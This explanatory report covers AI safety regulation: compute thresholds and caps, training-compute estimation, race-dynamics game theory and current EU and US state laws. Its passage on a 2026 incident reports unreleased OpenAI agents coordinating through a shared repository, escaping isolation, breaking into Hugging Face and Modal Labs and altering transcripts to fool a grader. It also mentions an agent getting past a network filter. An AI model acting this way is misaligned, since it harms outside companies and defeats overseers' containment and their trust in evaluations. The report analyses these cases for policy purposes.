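# Binding AI safety standards and caps on compute or power use

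## What the proposals would limit, and how it is measured

Binding AI safety standards are requirements that a law or treaty places on developers of advanced AI, with a penalty for breaking them. Caps on compute or power are legal limits on how much computing power ("compute") or electricity those developers may use. Supporters want governments to be able to prevent a dangerous system from being built, or at least from reaching the public. Opponents doubt that such rules would cover the right systems, or that anyone could enforce them across borders. Some rules are already law, mostly as duties to test and report, but the strictest limits on compute exist only as drafts.

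Many of the proposals specify an amount of compute, which can serve as either a threshold or a cap. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. A compute cap is an amount that nobody may exceed, at least without special permission.

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication). The article does not forbid such a model, but its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties of testing, incident reporting and security. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.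 The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU figure. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. Runs above the cap, which the paper calls the "Strict Threshold", would be banned unless the treaty's technical body granted an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

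*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, defends thresholds as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and concedes that training compute is not a precise indicator of harm. This is a good defence of a threshold but a much weaker one of a cap, because under a cap the compute figure alone determines what is allowed, with no closer scrutiny afterward.

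### What counts as training

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The first and usually longest stage is pre-training, in which an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch of a very large dataset to make the model's predictions more accurate. For a language model, the data is text cut into word fragments called tokens. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests or do tasks, and it does not change the parameters.

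These stages can use very different amounts of compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) gives a rare public breakdown. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 2,664,000 chip-hours to pre-train its model, 119,000 to teach it to handle longer texts, and only 5,000 for post-training, less than 0.2% of the total. That split could change. Scher and colleagues identify future methods that get much more from fine-tuning or inference as a major risk to their agreement, and their draft sets a separate, lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

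Each inference request uses little compute, but the total can be very large. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that for a system with hundreds of millions of users, it can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Neither the EU threshold nor the MIRI cap counts inference compute, so a developer could stay under both and still run its model on any number of chips.

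There is also no agreed standard for what counts toward a model's training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU uses a cumulative total, which the European Commission (2025) defines in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data, the compute used to generate it counts, even for data the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. Compute for evaluations does not count, nor does compute for failed experiments that taught the engineers something but did not contribute to the model's training.

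The exclusion with the largest consequences may be distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). The compute that went into the teacher does not count toward the student's total. DeepSeek-V3 acquired some of its reasoning ability this way, from a model in the company's R1 series. The exclusion is understandable, since the compute behind a long chain of teachers would be impractical to add up, but the abilities of two models with the same official figure may depend on quite different amounts of compute.

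### Estimating the size of a training run

A rule of thumb gives the compute for a large language model without any access to the machines:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

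DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V3. The parameter count needs more care, because the report gives two: 671 billion in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts that sends each token through only a few of them. Idle parameters do almost no arithmetic, so the active figure is the right one:

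C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues give the same figure, rounded to 3 × 10^24. That is about three times the MIRI cap and about a third of the EU threshold.

Using the total of 671 billion parameters instead gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times higher and well above the EU threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the Commission's version of the formula refers to the total number of parameters. However, the Commission offers that formula only for some "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating compute, and this mistake is an example.

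A second method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip. If it does half-precision arithmetic as fast as Nvidia's H100, at 989 trillion operations per second, the pre-training chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 operations at top speed. The 3.3 × 10^24 estimate implies that they achieved roughly 35% of that, which is believable for a large cluster. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which would raise the estimate to 4.7 × 10^24.

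Two credible methods can differ by about 40% on a well-documented model. The Commission lets developers choose either, asks them to record their assumptions, and accepts an error of 30%. The choice of method could determine the legal status of a model close to a threshold, though it doesn't affect DeepSeek-V3, because every estimate between 3 and 5 × 10^24 falls on the same side of both thresholds.

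### Operations, speed, power and energy

FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many operations a chip or cluster of chips performs per second. Some writers use "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the total, which often causes confusion. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. On the same analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed, power in watts is the rate at which it burns fuel, and energy in watt-hours is the fuel it has burned.

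A cap on total FLOP limits the size of a single training run, regardless of how long it takes or what hardware it uses. It does not limit the number of runs or how the model is used afterwards.

A limit on FLOP/s lengthens the time a developer needs to reach a given total of operations, but does not cap that total. The MIRI draft would require owners to place any group of chips faster than 16 H100s, hardware worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need around a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a run at the 10^24 cap would take about two years. The speed limit helps enforce the limit on the total by making a large secret run on unmonitored chips impractically slow.

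*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites 10^20 FLOP/s as a figure that regulatory proposals use for whole clusters. This is the combined top speed of about 100,000 H100s. If such a cluster could run at full speed, it would cross the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in about 28 hours.

Power and energy are less direct measures of what most supporters of limits worry about. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts. If the H800 draws the same, the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster needed at most about 1.4 megawatts at any moment, and the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took at most about 2 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. A one-megawatt power cap on that site would have forced DeepSeek to train more slowly or on fewer chips, but would not have prevented a run of the same size. An annual energy limit restricts average power over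 the year, so a developer could still run its chips at high power for two months and leave them idle for the rest of the year.

Unlike a limit on FLOP, an electricity limit covers everything in the building, because a meter cannot distinguish training from inference, or either from ordinary cloud computing. A fixed electricity limit also allows more computation over time, as each generation of chips performs more operations per watt. Electricity limits therefore suit people concerned about the grid, water or local electricity bills, but they are an imprecise way to stop a particular kind of model.

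### Why regulators chose compute

Scher and colleagues propose limiting training by the amount of compute it uses. They would prefer to limit it by what the finished system can do, but write that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, also use compute, which they call an indirect proxy for risk. They argue that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that testers have not thought of.

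*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute as a point of control. The group included researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The paper describes data, algorithms and compute as the inputs to an AI system. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and four things follow from that or go along with it.

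Large-scale compute is detectable because a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached so far, often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. Compute is excludable because a government or chip owner can deny a particular user access to the hardware. It is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and operations, unlike the quality of an idea. Finally, the supply chain is very concentrated. A few companies dominate chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a rule that binds them affects nearly everyone downstream.

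The claim about quantity needs the most qualification. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That is largely right for hardware, but the figure for a model's training compute depends on the counting rules. The choice between active and total parameters alone changed the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 by a factor of eighteen. A regulator can fix this problem by writing better counting rules, but they would not fix a vague standard such as "advanced" or "powerful".

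Another advantage of measuring compute is that a developer can estimate the total before training, from the number of chips, parameters and tokens it plans to use. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model to test. For a threshold, an advance estimate is convenient because it gives the regulator early notice. A cap would be nearly useless without one, because its purpose is to prevent the model from being built.

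*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that developers cannot easily evade a threshold, because using less compute to stay below it will generally produce a weaker and so less risky model. This argument holds only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, which is why the AI Act instructs the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary. Sastry and colleagues also warn that specialised models trained on little compute could be dangerous in narrow fields, and that controls on compute bring their own risks to privacy and the distribution of power.

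### Five things to regulate

Some proposals would regulate training compute. Others would impose duties on developers, set conditions for continuing development, govern how developers split compute between safety research and other work, or restrict data centre construction. The examples below differ widely in legal standing.

| What the rule regulates | An example | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties | EU AI Act: developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Law in force |
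| Permission to continue | Scher and colleagues: US and Chinese inspectors must approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they start, and the treaty's technical body can pause them | Treaty draft |
| Training compute | Scher and colleagues: no training run above 10^24 FLOP | Treaty draft |
| Division of compute | OpenAI's promise in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI | Voluntary pledge by a company |
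| Electricity and buildings | US Senator Bernie Sanders's call in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new AI data centres | Political demand |

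## The argument for legal force, and the argument against it

A law takes longer to write than a company's promise and is harder to change, so supporters of binding rules have to explain why promises would not be enough. They argue that an AI developer would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, that slowing down alone means losing ground to rivals, and that any developer can withdraw its promise. They conclude that only an enforceable rule can change what all developers do.

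The argument for legal force begins with the one economists make for regulating pollution. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a developer $20 billion but carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs the world $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. But the developer's shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. If the company is worth $1 trillion, their expected loss is at most $10 billion, and the release looks profitable to them. A court could order the company to pay for the damage afterwards, but it could not collect the other $4 trillion.

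These numbers are invented, and the argument works only if the harm exceeds what the company could pay. For smaller accidents, ordinary liability may be enough.

### When mutual assurance is enough

The second step in the argument is that competition discourages companies from slowing down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they described "intense competitive pressure" against doing so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating. The comparison holds only if the companies' payoffs fit that pattern.

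Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. When both make the same choice, neither gains on the other and each earns 4, in arbitrary units. When only one races, it earns 7 and the other earns 1. If either or both race, they also create a risk of a catastrophe that would harm both companies. Let d be each company's own expected loss from that risk. A's payoffs are below, and B's are the mirror image.

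| What the companies do | A's payoff | If d = 1 | If d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A races, B slows down | 7 − d | 6 | 3 |
| A slows down, B races | 1 − d | 0 | −3 |
| Both race | 4 − d | 3 | 0 |

If d is 1, A does better by racing whatever B does: it gets 6 instead of 4 if B slows down, and 3 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and earn 3, although both would have earned 4 by slowing down. This is a true prisoner's dilemma. Promises to slow down don't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other will keep its own. If racing carries an expected fine of more than 3, however, slowing down is the better choice whatever the other company does. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so if inspectors catch one offender in three, the fine must exceed 9.

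If d is 4, A should slow down when B does, because slowing down earns it 4 and racing earns it 3. It should still race if B races. Economists call this an assurance game. Both sides can slow down without the threat of a fine if each is confident enough that the other will. If A thinks B will slow down with probability q, then slowing down earns A an average of 4q + (1 − q)(1 − d), and racing earns it an average of q(7 − d) + (1 − q)(4 − d). Slowing down earns more when q is greater than 3/d, which is 75% when d is 4.

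The dividing line is d = 3, the amount a company gains by racing while its rival holds back. Each company's own share of the expected loss may stay below 3 even when the expected loss to society is enormous, and in that case assurances will not be enough.

Even above the line, it gets harder to be sure that every rival will slow down as the number of companies grows. If A has five rivals that decide independently, it must be about 94% sure of each one to be 75% sure that all of them will slow down.

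*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In the first, they pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause, and in the third they share an auditor whose findings bind them all. The first three could work in an assurance game. The fourth makes the tests and the pause a legal duty, and a prisoner's dilemma needs something like it. An agreement among competitors to slow down might break competition law, so even in an assurance game developers could need legislation, though only to permit the agreement.

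The table assumes the two companies are evenly matched. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model in which one side is ahead, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI. Two of the model's four outcomes resemble the two columns above. In another, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up, so a promise from the leader doesn't help. According to the newspaper, that outcome ends in the model when the laggard comes to expect more harm from catastrophe.

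### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, is a clear example of the third step, that companies can take their promises back. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safeguards that it promised to have in place as its models became more capable. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic called the policy the first of its kind and said that more than 16 companies had since committed to safety plans. The policy included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate.

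Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same reasoning appears in the table's third row, where a company slows down while its rival races. No regulator had to approve the change, and Anthropic faced no penalty for it.

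Anthropic had made safety central to its reputation, but it still decided that it could not promise to stop if other developers kept going. One company's revision doesn't prove that every promise will fail, and a policy written in 2023 may have needed rewriting.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Supporters of regulation most often cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, an internal benchmark of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The test used many agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools, and each was supposed to work in isolation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts that the agents began to communicate through a shared software repository. They reached the open internet and, according to Axios, broke into at least two outside companies: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models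 and datasets, and Modal Labs. They also altered transcripts of their activity to try to fool the automated grader.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, whereas some press accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably caused it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

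The incident supports some rules better than others. The model was unreleased, so a law that applied only from release would not have covered it. OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had attacked another company, so a duty to report incidents would have achieved little in that week without a duty to monitor. A cap on training compute would not have addressed the immediate problem, a failure of containment. There is no clear evidence that competition caused the lapse, although a company in less of a hurry might have checked its isolation more carefully.

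The cause of such hacks matters a great deal for the design of a law, although Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers it irrelevant whether they come from an uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence. Inspections and fines can reduce negligence, as they do in other industries, but they cannot make companies adopt a method of control that nobody has invented.

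### Restraint without law

OpenAI slowed down after the breach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) records that it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past a network filter during training, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

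Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

These pauses show that companies will sometimes slow down without a law. An accident seems to have raised d by turning a distant danger into a threat to the company's own reputation and operations. But the pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, each company chose the terms of its own pause, and both companies were at the front of the field. The race argument is about a developer giving up many months while a close rival keeps going, and nobody has yet seen that happen.

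Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more hopeful account of competition, describing a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. This could spread practices that help with hiring and require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up its lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by staying in front, also draws others into the race to build more powerful systems. Amodei's essay also sets out principles for legislation, so he does not rely on example alone.

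### What the industry asked for, and what it got

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. thezvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They did not ask for a slowdown at that time or for any particular law. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

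OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But only a small share of the labs' employees signed. One tally that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn headcounts, puts the share at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

Critics found the request too weak or too vague. Nate Soares of MIRI, the organisation behind the draft treaty, accused the signatories of playing down the danger and asked what good "security measures" would do once AI systems began to improve themselves in earnest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, complained that "pacing" could mean almost any policy. It proposed a narrower definition, which involved identifying the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging companies to move staff and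 compute elsewhere if they cross one.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He conceded that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack does not establish that forecast.

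He proposed three steps, each of which asks something different of government:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.
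- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The evaluators would raise q in the payoff table, because each company could learn whether its rivals were keeping their word. Amodei did not think this assurance would be enough. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he called regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", since it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

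Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, according to Alberto. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor makes an independent assessment, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

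*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord imposes no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. This makes it weak in both of the games above. It cannot resolve a prisoner's dilemma because it sets no penalty. It might give companies some assurance about one another, but auditors report to each company's own board, and rivals have no obvious way to see those reports. The signatories did say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

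### Objections to legal force

One objection is that politicians would be writing rules for a danger nobody yet understands. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization". The example is weaker than it looks, because the same article says OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam rather than the destruction of civilization. But findings from IFP, which favours some action, support the underlying objection. IFP finds good evidence that companies are automating AI research, but much less on how dangerous this would be or whether pacing would help. It also notes that Anthropic's own tests show capabilities growing faster, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent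 speed-up as of August 2026.

IFP's answer is to act conditionally. Governments would prepare now, with measures worth having even if the risk is small, and restrictions would begin only after a company crossed a threshold. This is a good answer for monitoring and research but a less satisfying one for a binding cap, because somebody still has to choose the threshold before the evidence is in. Waiting also has a downside. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a full day to say hello, and points out that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

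Other critics suspect the companies' motives. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires the regulation that governs it. The American Conservative applies this to Amodei's plan and predicts a cartel in which heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". It reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Hot Air alleges more broadly that the institutions Amodei would rely on have financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

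The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Lawfare reports Amodei's argument that state laws in California and New York do this, because their duties apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, but it adds that startups dispute whether the exemption spares them. The exemption also doesn't fully answer the cartel objection, because a limit on the pace of progress would protect whichever large company was ahead when the limit began, even if it cost small companies nothing. If the worry is who pays the evaluators, a public body could appoint and fund them, which would mean more government involvement.

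Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion of Amodei but draws a different lesson. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and calls the present commercial race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". In his view, the companies' self-interest is a reason to keep them from writing the rules, but it doesn't justify having no rules.

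The last two objections, rigidity and the abuse of power, are difficult to answer together. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares a rule that fixes the share of compute a company may use to improve its models with a rule that limits the danger assessors find in its work. The fixed share is easy to check, but most of the extra time it gained would come while models were still relatively weak, when extra time is least useful. The danger limit could adapt and would reward a company for choosing safer methods, but it depends on judgement, which a hostile government could use against a company it disliked. The group argues that a compute-based slowdown would avoid this abuse because it "would apply to all frontier companies equally".

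That holds only while the rule has no exceptions. The MIRI draft allows its technical body to grant them, and whoever grants exceptions can favour some applicants. Legislators can make a fixed number less rigid by letting a regulator amend it, as the EU has done with its threshold, but this too gives officials more discretion. An article in The Blaze warns that an international regime would go beyond safety and import foreign restrictions on what AI systems may say. A narrow law that regulates only training or security would be harder to misuse in this way than a general power to approve models.

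Power could also become concentrated without such a law. IFP warns that a company that automates its own research could have internal systems far more capable than anything available to the public, and use them for economic dominance, cyber operations or persuasion.

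## Safety duties in current law and in bills before Congress

By the time the AI companies signed the White House Accord, the European Union and three US states had already enacted laws for developers of frontier models, and members of Congress were working on several bills. These laws and bills mostly require disclosure, such as publishing a safety plan, describing the tests a company ran, or reporting an accident. A substantive standard goes further by setting a level of safety that a model or its developer must reach, and disclosing a shortfall does not satisfy it. Some laws fall between the two, letting each company write its own safety plan but penalising it for not following the plan.

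### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers than the US state laws do. It applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Article 55 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to reduce systemic risks, as well as meet testing, reporting and security requirements.

Reducing risk is a substantive duty, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance, leaves most of that judgement to the companies. Each company defines its own tiers of risk and decides in advance which it would accept. If a model's risks are unacceptable by those criteria, the company should hold the model back until it has reduced them.

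The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so in practice it can stop a model only after the public has it.

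### California's retreat from a substantive standard

In 2024, California lawmakers tried to set a substantive standard with SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. It would have prohibited developers from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Its other requirements included safety testing, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts developer liability among the bill's most controversial provisions.

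Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He was objecting more to which models the bill covered than to its safety standard. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold and dropped the standard.

In between, experts whom Newsom had asked for advice proposed a different approach, "trust but verify". Under the system outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning: legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed.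 SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws later.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and, every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also extends whistleblower protections, according to the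 Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

A company that fails to publish or report, makes false statements, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty is small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, and one with $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour.

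Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for stricter rules, objects more fundamentally in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply by declaring that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The company could also abandon a commitment by publishing an updated policy. SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause in February 2026, when the law had been in force for nearly eight weeks.

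The Hugging Face intrusion shows how narrow the duty to report incidents is. Most of SB 53's categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the intrusion caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents altered transcripts to fool an automated grader, but lawyers could dispute whether that meets every part of the definition. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attack, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. If the suit relies on SB 53, a court may have to decide whether the agents' conduct fits the definition.

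Some defenders of disclosure think a stricter law would be worse. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on someone using what the companies disclose. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries, which are due even when nothing has changed, could become a formality that obscures the real risks.

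### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was similarly softened. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that it be amended to be close to SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

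Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Like the other two laws, it targets companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Unlike them, it requires annual audits of developers' safety practices by independent third parties, which Edinger (2026) described in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* before Pritzker signed the bill. The audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

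One of ARI's complaints about SB 53 is that without third-party verification, the state would enforce it only in egregious cases. Audits address this complaint, since an auditor can discover that a company has skipped tests it promised to run. But a company that promised very little can pass a compliance audit while its model remains dangerous. The auditor would need a standard written by someone other than the company to fail that model.

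CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that across the states the most demanding bills failed, and the ones that became law were modest and matched existing industry practice.

### California's auditors, and what may follow

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws regulating AI auditors that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the state from 1 January 2029. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

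SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of government-approved auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but SB 813 offers a legal incentive. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability, as Moses puts it.

On 18 November Newsom published recommendations for much stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that, under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The baseline standards would be the largest change, because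 no California law now sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

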